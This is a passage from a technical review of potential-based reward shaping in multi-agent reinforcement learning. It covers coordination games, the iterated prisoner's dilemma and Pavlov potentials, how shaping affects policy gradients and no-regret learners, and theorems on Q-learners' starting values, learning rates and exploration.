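Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game based on one by Craig Boutilier. Two agents each choose between actions a and b three times per episode. In the first step, only the first agent's choice matters. One action leads to a safe route with a reward of 9. The other leads to a state where the reward is 10 if the agents choose the same action and −10 if they don't.

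Neither agent gains by letting the other down, so this is not a social dilemma. But the risky route is better than the safe one only if the agents coordinate reliably. If they match with probability p, the risky route yields 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 9 only when p is above 95%. Early in training, when the agents choose more or less at random, it yields about 0. The game has equilibria in which the agents coordinate and one in which they take the safe route.

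The agents were ε-greedy Q-learners with a discount factor of 1. The good potential was 5 for the starting state, 10 for the state where the agents must coordinate, 15 for the state they reach by coordinating, and 0 elsewhere. The bad potential was the same, except that it moved the 15 to the state reached by failing to coordinate. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes and measured behaviour over the last 100 episodes of each run.

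The agents coordinated 72% of the time without shaping, 100% with the good potential, and 0% with the bad one. The agents with the bad potential learned the safe route, which is an equilibrium of the original game, rather than the failure that the potential seemed to reward. They learned it after about 10,000 episodes, while the unshaped agents took about 29,000 to settle.

The agents learned to miscoordinate consistently only when Devlin and Kudenko used a bonus that was not potential-based. It gave 10 points for reaching the coordination state and a further 30 for failing to coordinate there. Failing was then worth −10 + 10 + 30 = 30, while coordinating was worth 20, not counting the 5 points that every route earned for returning to the starting state.

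Devlin and Kudenko describe the shaping of the first two moves but do not say whether they also shaped the third, which closes the episode. If they did, the terms add up to the same total on every route. If they did not, the potentials also changed the payoffs:

| Route | Original reward | Good potential, last move unshaped | Bad potential, last move unshaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 10 | 20 | 5 |
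| Fail to coordinate | −10 | −15 | 0 |
| Safe | 9 | 4 | 4 |

With the good potential, the advantage of coordinating over the safe route would have grown from 1 point to 16, which would make the 100% result unsurprising. The result with the bad potential is some evidence that the last move was shaped. If it had not been, the risky route would have needed coordination only 80% of the time to beat the safe one, instead of 95%. We would then expect more coordination than without shaping, but there was none. This evidence is only indirect, since early learning could have pushed the other way.

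The result may also depend on how much the agents explored, but the paper gives neither the exploration rate nor the learning rate. If each agent keeps exploring with probability ε, the two agents match at most 95% of the time once ε reaches about 0.05, and coordinating would then no longer be worth more than the safe route during training.

Devlin and Kudenko's claim that shaped agents end up in an equilibrium of the original game also depends on the agents converging. Their agents converged within 30,000 episodes, but other independent learners may not. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) reviews theorems showing that there is no general guarantee that players will reach a Nash equilibrium when each adjusts without using the others' payoffs. It also discusses how noisy independent learners tend to settle on the equilibrium that is safer when they are unsure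 of their partner, even if another gives higher payoffs. Abboud and Gal found in their experiments that agents that explored too little could start to oscillate while the algorithm was still learning its shaping reward, and that more exploration reduced the problem.

### Learners that a potential cannot move

Some algorithms do not start from a table of guesses that a potential could change. One is exact policy-gradient ascent. Here the agent's strategy is a set of probabilities controlled by adjustable parameters θ, and each step changes the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return J(θ) fastest. With a potential-based term, the expected return becomes

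J'(θ) = J(θ) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₀) does not depend on θ, so the direction and size of the step are unchanged. This is true of every agent at every step, even while the others are learning. If all of them start with the same probabilities as they did without the shaping term, they follow the same path to the same end point. Different starting probabilities can still lead these learners to different equilibria, but the designer would have to change those probabilities directly.

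The same conclusion follows from the agent's advantages. An action's advantage is how much more it is worth than the agent's average play in that state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) shows that a potential-based term lowers both the action's value and the average value by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same. An exact gradient has no estimation errors for the potential to change, but a Q-learner acts on estimates that are still wrong, and the potential changes those errors.

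Replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in a population of strategies, are also unaffected. A strategy's share xᵢ grows at the rate

xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where fᵢ is its average payoff and f̄ is the average across the population. If every strategy starts from the same state, the shaping term lowers each fᵢ by Φ(s₀). It lowers f̄ by the same amount, so the difference does not change. A population heading for permanent defection will still get there, whatever the potential.

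### Gradients estimated from play

An agent usually has to estimate the gradient from the games it plays. The simplest method raises the probability of each action the agent took, in proportion to the return that followed. Shaped rewards lower the return from state s by Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline, a number that is subtracted from the return and does not depend on the action.

Suppose an agent in CC faces a Pavlov player and cooperates with probability one half. As calculated earlier, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting once is worth 29.2. In the usual parametrisation with a single preference for cooperating, the agent's step is half the return when it cooperates and minus half the return when it defects, multiplied by the learning rate. The table leaves out the learning rate:

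| Potential of CC | Step after cooperating | Step after defecting | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | −14.6 | +0.2 |
| 29.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 40 | −5 | +5.4 | +0.2 |

The average step is the same for every potential, but the individual steps vary much more under some potentials than others. In this example, a potential of 29.6 removes the variation, while a potential of 0 or 40 leaves a lot of it. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that, for a single agent, potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can increase its variance.

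The potential may still affect where such an agent ends up. With a potential of 0, the agent becomes much more likely to repeat whichever move it made first, while with a potential of 40 it becomes less likely to do so. This change in its probabilities also changes its next expected step. In a game with several equilibria, these early steps could determine which one the agents reach.

Research on single agents supports this caution. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that the noise in the gradient estimates and the curvature of the objective are not enough to explain how such learners behave. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studied natural policy gradient, a variant in which the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline. Using each state's value as the baseline still ensures that the agent converges to an optimal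 policy, mainly by making the updates less aggressive. Neither result shows which potential would lead several learners to cooperate.

Many algorithms also learn an estimate V(s) of each state's value. They evaluate a move partly by r + γV(s') − V(s), which compares the reward and the estimated value of the new state with the estimated value of the old one. By Wiewiora's argument, adding a shaping term is equivalent to raising each state's initial estimate by Φ(s). While the estimates are still wrong, these higher starting values can push the agent toward states with a high potential, much as they do for a Q-learner.

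The size of this push depends on how far ahead the algorithm looks before it relies on its value estimates. The 2015 paper on advantage estimation introduces a parameter λ for this. At λ = 0, the algorithm uses the reward from one step and the estimate for the next state. At λ = 1, it uses all the later rewards, and V(s) serves only as a baseline. A potential should therefore have its strongest systematic effect when λ is low and the value estimates are still poor, while at λ = 1 it has only the effects of a baseline.

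### Steering with a limited budget

Over a long run, a potential-based term adds very little total reward, because it later subtracts almost all the reward it gives. Can a designer limited to such a small total reward steer every kind of learner? *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem, in which a mediator watches agents play a game repeatedly and may pay them after each round.

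The only assumption about the agents is that they have vanishing regret. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned and what the agent earned. Regret vanishes if its average per round goes to zero. The payments, which cannot be negative, count toward both amounts.

Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough to steer all such learners in every game. In their example, two players can coordinate on A or on the better option B, and a mediator with total budget B₀ wants them to choose B. For the first B₀² rounds, the players can play any equilibrium of the game with payments. After that, they both choose A whenever this is an equilibrium given the payments on offer. When it is not, some combination of moves must pay them more than half a point in total, so they play that instead, which can happen at most 2B₀ times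 before the budget runs out. With a budget of 10 points, they therefore choose A in all but at most 120 rounds, however long the game lasts, and their regret is still low enough to satisfy the assumption.

The mediator can steer players if its total budget can grow, even if the average payment per round goes to zero. In a game with simultaneous moves, the mediator pays a small bonus for the desired action and compensates players who chose it when others did not. This makes the desired action best for each player, whatever the others do. Once everyone plays it, only the small bonus remains. For typical learners, the average payment falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the game lasts 10,000 times as long, the average payment is a tenth as large, but the total is 1,000 times as large.

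The impossibility result does not carry over to potential-based terms, because it concerns the worst case and so does not show that ordinary Q-learners will resist steering. It also assumes that the mediator can never take points away. Without that assumption, a simple scheme works in the coordination game, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each round, the designer deducts 2 points from each player and returns them to anyone who chooses B, so it never gives out more points than it takes. B is then better by at least 1 point whatever the other player does, and agents with vanishing regret must eventually choose it almost always.

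Some learners cannot distinguish a potential-based term from this scheme. For example, each player could have a potential of 2 after a round in which it chose B and 0 otherwise, with γ set to 1. Choosing B now adds 2 points, and having chosen B in the previous round subtracts 2. These adjustments can never total more than 2 points, however long the game lasts. But an agent that judges each round separately cannot change what it did last round, so it treats the deduction as fixed and values choosing B now at 2 points more.

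An agent that looks ahead counts the next round's deduction, which cancels the bonus. But an agent that considers only the current round has a discount factor of 0, so a term calculated with γ = 1 is not potential-based for that agent and can change the game's equilibria. In the running example, a potential of 2 for a player's own cooperation would affect such an agent like the plain 2-point bonus for cooperating described earlier.

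## Building a potential from a cooperative strategy

A potential moves a Q-learner by changing its early estimates, so a designer has to decide which states should look good early on. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman took the numbers from a cooperative equilibrium. The procedure of Babes and colleagues has three steps:

1. List the strategies that the agents' memory allows, and keep those that are subgame-perfect against themselves.
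2. Pick one that benefits both players.
3. Work out what each state is worth when both players follow that strategy, and use these values as the potential.

In the running example, three strategies remain after the first step: always defect, grim and Pavlov. Pavlov has by far the highest average reward under exploration, so the potential comes from its values. The potential is 30 after matching moves (CC or DD) and 28 after a mismatch (CD or DC).

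The reason for using state values comes from work on single agents, where such a potential can make learning the best behaviour almost immediate.

Babes and colleagues do not report the values of their potentials. The values 30 and 28 assume that neither player makes a mistake. If both players make mistakes in 5% of their moves, a matching state is worth about 27.5 and a mismatch about 25.7, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8.

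### The first shaped rewards

Suppose the last round was mutual cooperation and the agent now defects on a cooperator. It gets 4 points from the game, and the shaping term adds 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −4.8, so its shaped reward is −0.8. The other cases work the same way:

| This round | Game reward | Shaped reward after matching moves | Shaped reward after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | 2 |
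| Agent defects on a cooperator | 4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Agent cooperates with a defector | 0 | −4.8 | −2.8 |
| Both defect | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The two shaped columns differ by 2 points in every row, because the shaping term subtracts the old state's potential whatever the agent does. If all the agent's estimates start at 0, its first updates move them toward these numbers.

Under the shaped rewards, defecting no longer looks better against every partner. The rewards now form a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, mutual cooperation gives higher rewards, and a player who cooperates alone does worst. In the usual story, two hunters can catch a stag together or gather food separately, but neither can catch a stag alone.

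If the partner cooperates with probability p, then after matching moves cooperating brings −4.8(1 − p) on average and defecting brings −0.8p − 2(1 − p). Cooperating is better when 3.6p > 2.8, which means the partner must cooperate in more than 7/9, or about 78%, of rounds.

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses such a threshold to describe basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which a learning process ends in a given equilibrium. In its model, each player holds a belief about how likely its partner is to cooperate, plays the best response to that belief, and revises it after seeing the partner's move. The players end up cooperating if both beliefs start above the threshold and defecting if both start below it. If the beliefs start on different sides, the outcome depends on the learning rule.

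A Q-learner has no explicit belief about its partner, but its estimates average over the partner's past moves, so the partner's rate of cooperation affects them much as a belief would. Against a partner that chooses at random, the shaped reward after matching moves averages −2.4 for cooperating and −1.4 for defecting. The unshaped payoffs average 1.5 and 2.5. Defecting yields one point more in both cases, so the potential does not make cooperation look better against such a partner.

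It also does not favour cooperation at the outset, because both actions start with equal estimates in every state. After the agent tries each action once following CC, at a learning rate of 0.01, its estimates depend on what its partner did. If the partner cooperated, the estimate is 0 for cooperating and −0.008 for defecting. If the partner defected, it is −0.048 for cooperating and −0.02 for defecting.

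### Repeated offers

The potential is so high that it can still help against a partner that defects. In state DD, each round of mutual defection at first lowers the agent's estimate for defecting by 0.02, while each failed attempt to cooperate lowers its estimate for cooperating by 0.048. The agent takes whichever move has the higher estimate, so it initially cooperates on about three of every ten visits to DD. An unshaped learner whose estimates start at 0 earns 1 by defecting there and 0 by cooperating, so it keeps defecting except when it explores.

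The shaped agent's offers can continue for a long time. Even if it always defected against a permanent defector, its estimate for mutual defection would need about 700 updates to fall halfway from 30 to the true value of 10. During this time, a learning partner has more chances to explore at the right moment and learn the value of mutual cooperation.

A potential of 30 in every state would also produce such offers, but it would not create a stag hunt, because defecting on a cooperator would still earn one point more than cooperating. The method therefore uses both a high starting level, which keeps the agent trying both moves, and a gap between matching and mismatching states, which makes mutual cooperation look better than exploitation.

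### Leading and following

Babes and colleagues wanted an agent that could both lead and follow. A follower assumes that its opponent's strategy is fixed and looks for the best response. A leader assumes that its opponent will adapt, and behaves so that the opponent adapts in a way that benefits both. A leader and a follower usually do well together, but two leaders or two followers may do badly.

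A leader keeps to one strategy and lets its opponent, the follower, adapt to it. Q-learning is a good follower, and tit-for-tat is a good leader because the best response to it is to cooperate. An unconditional cooperator is also a leader, but its opponent adapts by exploiting it.

They tested four strategies against a Q-learner and against an unconditional cooperator. As before, each pairing had 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds, with one round of history and ε = 0.1, and the score was based on the last 5,000 rounds, counting only the tested strategy's payoff. The tested learners had a learning rate of 0.01, while the opposing Q-learner had a rate of 0.02 and never received shaping.

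For the games against a Q-learner, the table gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Against the unconditional cooperator it gives only the median, because the other two percentiles were within 0.002 of it:

| Tested strategy | Against a Q-learner | Against an unconditional cooperator (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.100, 0.105, 0.110 | 3.000 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.926, 2.930, 2.933 | 3.000 |
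| Q-learning | 1.507, 2.781, 2.923 | 3.965 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.253, 2.786, 2.811 | 3.965 |

Babes and colleagues included the two fixed strategies because careless shaping can produce them. For example, the 2-point bonus for cooperating described earlier would turn a learner into an unconditional cooperator, which earns almost nothing against a Q-learner. Tit-for-tat led the Q-learner most reliably but failed as a follower because it never exploited the unconditional cooperator.

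The shaped agent learned to exploit that opponent, although its potential at first made cooperating look better. In the equivalent starting table, CC begins at 30 and DC at 28. When the agent reaches DC while exploring, both moves there are worth more than 28, so the estimate for DC rises. Once it passes about 28.9, defecting from CC is worth more than 4 + 0.9 × 28.9 ≈ 30, and the agent begins to prefer it. The estimates then rise toward 40, the value of defecting forever.

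Babes and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted an agent that earns as much as it can against a fixed opponent, but it would be a failure for a designer who wants agents to treat cooperators well.

### What the shaping changed

Against a Q-learner, shaping helped only the poorer runs. It raised the 25th percentile from 1.507 to 2.253, left the median almost unchanged, and lowered the 75th percentile from 2.923 to 2.811.

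It is unclear how many runs shaping kept from ending badly. The unshaped learner earned 1.507 or less in a quarter of its runs, and the shaped learner did so in fewer. But if most runs end either well or badly, the 25th percentile can jump when the share of bad runs falls from 26% to 24%. The published percentiles are compatible with a small change like this and with a much larger one. A count of the runs that ended in cooperation would have shown how large the change was.

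Judging what the agents were doing in the better runs requires knowing how often they slipped. A learner that intends to defect on an unconditional cooperator in every round earns 4 points minus its slip rate, so a score of 3.965 implies slips in 3.5% of moves. The unconditional cooperator's score of 0.105 against a Q-learner implies the same rate, because it earns 3 points only when the learner slips. At that rate, tit-for-tat against a cooperating learner should earn 2.930, exactly its median score. Under the usual ε-greedy rule, an ε of 0.1 would give a slip rate of 5%, and Babes and colleagues do not explain the difference.

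At a slip rate of 3.5%, two Pavlov players each earn about 2.80 points a round, and two permanent defectors each earn 1.07. The shaped agent's median and 75th percentile are both close to 2.80, so many of its runs may have ended with two Pavlov players. Its 25th percentile is only about two-thirds of the way from the defectors' score to the Pavlov players' score. Babes and colleagues describe the rewards as around 3 at all percentiles, which overstates the 25th.

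The unshaped learner's 75th percentile of 2.923 is more than two Pavlov players could earn on average, and close to the 2.93 that two unconditional cooperators would get with the same slips. Two such cooperators are not in equilibrium, but learners may take a long time to discover this if they seldom reach the states that would correct their estimates. Usui and Ueda saw something similar in a simulation with a discount factor of 0.2, where a learner ended up playing grim although the theory predicted permanent defection. Some of its estimates had stayed wrong because it had too little experience of the relevant states. The tested agent may also have sometimes gained at its partner's expense, since the score covers only one side.

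The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the potential's gap from that of its height, because Babes and colleagues compared the potential only with a table that started at 0. A third group with the same high starting estimate in every state would have helped. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) suggests that height may matter. In its simulations, Q-learners with pessimistic starting estimates cooperated less than those with optimistic ones across the whole range of parameters.

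### The authors' caveats and later uses

Babes and colleagues present the experiments as preliminary and warn that the result is sensitive to the learning rate. If the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts first, becomes a follower, and loses the advantage of shaping. They consider this unavoidable for an agent meant both to lead and to follow.

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) applies the method to a planning agent with several opponents. The potential favours states in which at least one opponent is following the planner. The aim is for the planner to lead early in learning, while the opponents' strategies are still changing, and so alter the basins of attraction.

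Peysakhovich and Lerer cite the 2008 work as an option for designers who know the structure of the game. They wanted a method for agents entering an unfamiliar environment, so they changed one agent's objective instead. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses a potential based on estimates of each agent's contribution, but for a team with a shared task rather than a social dilemma.

More recent work has looked at leading without a designed potential. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two agents built on language models played a repeated stag hunt and ended in the worse equilibrium in nine of ten baseline runs. Training one agent to influence how the other learned could overcome this failure. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and bring a defecting partner to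 cooperate. Babes and colleagues asked a similar question, but this paper considers games in which cooperation requires a whole pattern of behaviour.

### Other strategies and other scales

The same procedure gives a very different potential if the designer starts from grim. Two grim players earn 30 in total from CC and 10 from any other state. For each of the three equilibrium strategies, the table shows how often the partner must cooperate before cooperating looks better in the first updates:

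| Strategy | CC | CD or DC | DD | Required rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | None is enough |
| Pavlov | 30 | 28 | 30 | More than 7/9 |
| Grim | 30 | 10 | 10 | More than 1/18 |

Grim's potential steers agents toward mutual cooperation (CC) much more strongly than Pavlov's because it gives CC a higher value than mutual defection (DD). Pavlov's potential gives both states the same value, since two Pavlov players cooperate after either one. Those equal values are correct for two agents that already play Pavlov, but they give little help to agents that are still defecting.

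A designer could therefore use grim's values without wanting the agents to play grim, which does badly when players make mistakes. The potential's influence fades as the agents learn, so they could still settle on Pavlov. But the table covers only the first updates, and Babes and colleagues tested only Pavlov's potential, so it is not known whether grim's would work better over a whole run.

Instead of changing the strategy, the designer could widen the gap in Pavlov's potential. If matching states exceed mismatching ones by Δ points, cooperating looks better in the first updates when

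p > (0.9Δ + 1) / 1.8Δ,

provided 0.9Δ is greater than 1. With a gap of 2 this gives 7/9, and with a gap of 10 it gives 5/9. The threshold never falls to one half, however wide the gap, because this kind of potential rewards mutual defection as much as mutual cooperation.

The potential also has to fit the scale of the payoffs. If all payoffs double and the potential stays at 30 and 28, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points while the gap in potential subtracts only 1.8, so defecting looks better again. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in schemes where agents give each other fixed incentives. These schemes sustained cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma while rewards kept their scale, but cooperation declined when the rewards drifted.

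### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential for each state cannot tell the agent which move to try. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well. In the version they call look-ahead advice, an agent that takes action a in state s and then a' in state s' receives the extra reward

γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a).

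For Pavlov, the designer can use the values calculated earlier for each move against a Pavlov partner. After matching moves, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 29.2, while after a mismatch cooperating is worth 25.2 and defecting is worth 28.

The terms still cancel along a path, except for −Φ(s, a), which depends on the agent's own move. Each learned estimate ends up lower by Φ(s, a) than it would be without the advice, so a different action can look best. Against a Pavlov partner, the true values equal the potentials, so all the shaped estimates would end at 0 and the agent could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

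The agent must therefore add the potential back when it acts, choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), and its updates must use the action this rule would pick in the next state. The scheme is then equivalent to an ordinary Q-learner that starts with Φ(s, a) in its table.

An agent with this advice starts out playing Pavlov. If its partner keeps defecting, the agent's combined estimate for cooperating in DD falls from 30 toward 25.2. At a learning rate of 0.01, it drops below the estimate for defecting, 29.2, after about eighteen failed attempts. With the state potential, an agent that has not yet tried defecting comes to favor it after a single failed attempt. Advice about actions could therefore make an agent a more persistent leader, but Babes and colleagues did not test this.

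Look-back advice, the companion to look-ahead advice, compares the agent's current state and action with the previous pair. The part of the shaping reward that does not cancel then depends on an action the agent has already taken, so the agent can choose its actions as usual. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) adapts advice about actions to agents that learn randomised strategies, on the grounds that a function of states alone may leave out useful information.

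### Searching for a potential

A designer who can simulate the game can search for suitable rewards instead of deriving a potential from a strategy. *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019) describes an outside designer who picks parameters that adjust agents' rewards, lets simulated agents learn with those rewards, and scores the outcome. The designer then chooses the next parameters using Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few trials.

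One variant allows only changes that preserve the game's equilibria, including potential-based terms. A fixed potential may lead agents to a worse equilibrium, but in this variant such a potential would get a low score and the search would try others.

Their theory covers only Markov potential games. In these games, a single function changes by exactly the amount that any agent gains when it alone switches strategy. (The designer does not choose this function, which is a property of the game and different from the potential used in shaping.)

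The running example is not a Markov potential game once the players have memory. Suppose play starts from CC and both players always cooperate. The first player gains 10 by switching to always defect. The second then gains 9 by switching to tit-for-tat, after which the first gains 17 by returning to unconditional cooperation. The second can then return to unconditional cooperation too, with no gain or loss. Both players are back where they started, so in a Markov potential game their gains would have to add up to 0, but here they add up to 36.

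A designer could still run the search on this game, but without the theory's guarantees. The natural score for each candidate would be the share of runs that end in cooperation, and each would need many runs because results vary so much. Testing one candidate as thoroughly as Babes and colleagues did takes 40 million rounds, so testing 150, the number of trials Mguni and colleagues used for a road network, would take 6 billion. The experiments by Mguni and colleagues used tolls and other changes to the payoffs, so they provide no evidence on how well the search finds a potential.

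### When the players prefer different equilibria

Two Pavlov players benefit equally in the prisoner's dilemma, but in some other games the choice of equilibrium also decides which player gains more. One example is chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Suppose a player gets 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 if both defect. The one-round game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one player defects while the other cooperates. Repeating either equilibrium forever with a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 40 to the defector and 10 to the cooperator.

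If a designer wants their own agent to be the defector, the procedure gives it a potential of 40 in every state, which makes its shaped rewards equal to its payoffs minus 4. In the first updates, only defecting on a cooperator keeps its estimate level, and every other outcome lowers it. An agent with a potential of 10 gets its payoffs minus 1, so giving way to a defector does not lower its estimate. A constant potential can therefore influence which agent yields, because it sets the payoff each agent initially needs to keep its estimate from falling. If both designers choose 40, both agents will hold out for the defector's payoff, and they may earn nothing in many rounds before one gives way.

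Babes and colleagues say further experiments suggested that shaping could guide learners to a chosen equilibrium in chicken and in Bach and Stravinsky, where two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. They published no data on either game.

*Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) studies a game of the second type between a leader and a Q-learning follower, which has ten learning episodes before the final game. The follower adapts slowly because it earns only 0.001 from the leader's preferred outcome. The leader's training can either count or ignore the leader's rewards from those episodes. Counting them also trains the leader to do well against a follower that has only partly adapted, which can worsen the leader's result in the final game.

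A shaped Q-learner always counts such rewards because it updates its estimates after every round. It can keep playing toward its preferred equilibrium only until these updates lower the estimates that shaping raised, so the pair reaches that equilibrium only if its partner adapts before then.

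## Setting starting values, learning rates and exploration

Whether a potential leads Q-learners to cooperation depends on the starting estimates it gives them, how fast they overwrite those estimates and how often they explore. Bertrand and colleagues proved a theorem that connects all three for Q-learners that start by always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and end up playing Pavlov.

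### From defection to Pavlov in three phases

In the theorem, the two players share one table (self-play). In the simplest version, they never explore, and they start in DD with a table that favours defecting in every state.

At first both players defect in every round, so they stay in mutual defection (DD) and update only their estimates for defecting there. In the running example, this estimate falls toward 10, the value of permanent mutual defection. The estimate for cooperating in DD stays at its starting value. If that value is above 10, the estimate for defecting eventually drops below it, and both players switch to lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates after DD and defects in every other state.

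Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation (CC) and mutual defection. Defecting in CC then earns 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on, which has a discounted value of (1 + 0.9 × 3)/(1 − 0.81) = 19.47. The estimate for defecting in CC moves toward 19.47, while the estimate for cooperating there does not change. If the estimate for cooperating started above 19.47, the players eventually prefer to cooperate in CC as well, and their strategy becomes Pavlov.

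From then on they cooperate in every round and update only the estimate for cooperating in CC, which moves toward 30. If that estimate started below 30, it rises, so the players have no reason to change again.

| Starting estimate | Limit | In the running example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in DD | above P/(1 − γ) | above 10 | Makes defectors try cooperation |
| Cooperating in DD | below (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) | below 19.47 | Keeps them cooperating after DD |
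| Cooperating in CC | above (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) | above 19.47 | Ends the alternation |
| Cooperating in CC | below R/(1 − γ) | below 30 | Keeps them in Pavlov |

Capping the starting estimate for cooperating in DD at 19.47 ensures that the estimate rises when the players first try it, because each attempt produces an update target of at least 3 + 0.9 × 19.47 ≈ 20.5. The theorem also requires the estimate for defecting in DD to start below the one for cooperating in CC. The number of rounds in each phase is roughly proportional to 1/α.

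### The conditions as potentials

Bertrand and colleagues do not discuss reward shaping, so the following translation is not theirs. It relies on the equivalence between potentials and starting tables.

Suppose the table starts at 0 for cooperating and 0.1 for defecting in every state, and the designer sets a potential of 15 for DD and 25 for CC. This is equivalent to an unshaped table that starts at 15 for cooperating and 15.1 for defecting in DD, and at 25 and 25.1 in CC. These values meet all the conditions. The potentials of CD and DC don't matter yet, because two players who share a table and don't explore always make the same move from a matching state.

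The shaped rewards for the four possible moves are:

| From | To DD | To CC |
|---|---|---|
| DD | −0.5 | 10.5 |
| CC | −10.5 | 0.5 |

Staying in mutual defection now gives a negative reward, and staying in mutual cooperation gives a positive one. The outer limits are 10 and 30 because a potential above 10 for DD turns the payoff of 1 into a loss, and a potential below 30 for CC leaves part of the payoff of 3 as a gain.

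At a learning rate of 0.01, the players reach Pavlov quickly. In the equivalent table, the estimate for defecting in DD falls from 15.1 to just below 15 in 20 rounds. The players then cooperate once, reach CC and defect there. This lowers the estimate for defecting in CC from 25.1 to 24.995, below the 25 for cooperating. After 22 rounds, the table's policy is Pavlov.

The 2008 potential, which Babes and colleagues took from Pavlov, assigns 30 to both CC and DD. The theorem does not apply to this potential because 30 is above the ceiling for DD and not below the ceiling for CC, which breaks two of the conditions.

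The potential can still work, because the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary. In the examples that Bertrand and colleagues plotted, however, starting tables that broke a condition did not reach Pavlov. Without exploration, the starting estimate for cooperating in DD can be as high as 3 plus 0.9 times the starting estimate for cooperating in CC, because updates still don't lower it at that level. Setting both estimates to 30 meets this limit exactly. Working through the updates with the same 0.1 advantage for defecting shows that the players reach Pavlov after 15 rounds and stay there.

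However, this leaves no margin for mistakes. If players slip in 5% of moves, a matching state is worth only about 27.5 to two Pavlov players, so an estimate of 30 for cooperating in CC would start to fall as soon as they settled on Pavlov. The potential of 25 is still below the true value, and the potential of 15 for DD is still above the 11.5 that permanent defection is worth with those slips.

### Adding exploration

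The second version of the theorem allows exploration. It states that the players reach a cooperative strategy with probability at least 1 − δ, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α, if exploration is rare enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium and

α ≤ C log(1/ε) / log(1/δ).

Here δ is the accepted risk of failure and C is a constant. Under this bound, more exploration or a smaller accepted risk requires a lower learning rate, but Bertrand and colleagues give no value for C, so a designer cannot calculate the rate from it. They also count lose-shift as a cooperative strategy in this version, although two lose-shift players average only 2 points a round in the running example.

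The proof requires that, in states other than DD, defecting start with a large enough lead that exploratory moves during the first phase don't reverse the table's preferences. With the payoffs of the running example and a learning rate of 0.01, the lead must exceed 0.8 points for each round in which someone explores, so a lead of 0.1 is too small for the guarantee. The designer could start with a larger lead in those states or reduce the learning rate, though agents may well reach Pavlov without meeting this requirement.

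Bertrand and colleagues tested combinations of learning rate and exploration rate with payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6. For each combination, they ran 100 games of 2,000 rounds from an optimistic table. Cooperation was more likely with lower learning rates and less exploration, and it never occurred at ε = 0.2. Their ε is the probability of taking the less preferred action, like the slip rate x used earlier, so their 0.2 corresponds to an ε of 0.4 under the usual convention.

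By their own formula, Pavlov remains an equilibrium with these payoffs up to a slip rate of about 0.255, which contradicts their explanation that the failure at 0.2 occurs because Pavlov is no longer an equilibrium. At 0.2, cooperating after a matching round is still better than defecting, but only by 0.12 points, compared with 0.76 without slips. The more likely cause is that ordinary fluctuations in the players' estimates are larger than this 0.12-point advantage, so the players cannot keep playing Pavlov.

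This game is also easier than the running example. Defecting on a Pavlov player gains 0.2 points and loses 1.6 in the next round, compared with a gain of 1 and a loss of 2 in the running example. Exploration rates that work in one game may therefore not work in the other.

Optimistic starting values let players explore less. Two unshaped defectors reach mutual cooperation (CC) only if both cooperate through random exploration in the same round. If each does so 5% of the time, this happens about once in 400 rounds. At 0.5%, it happens about once in 40,000 rounds, the full length of a run in the 2008 experiment. Players with a suitable potential don't need to wait for this, because they try cooperation when their estimates for defecting fall.

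### Neural networks

When a neural network produces the estimates, Bertrand and colleagues suggest setting the starting values by first training the network against an opponent that moves at random. Defecting is the best response to such an opponent, so the network learns to defect, but its estimates are optimistic because the opponent cooperates half the time.

In the running example, this training would give estimates of 25 for defecting and 24 for cooperating in every state. The 24 for cooperating in DD is above the ceiling of 19.47, so the theorem does not cover these starting values. They do meet the weaker requirement for players that do not explore, since 24 is less than 3 + 0.9 × 24 = 24.6.

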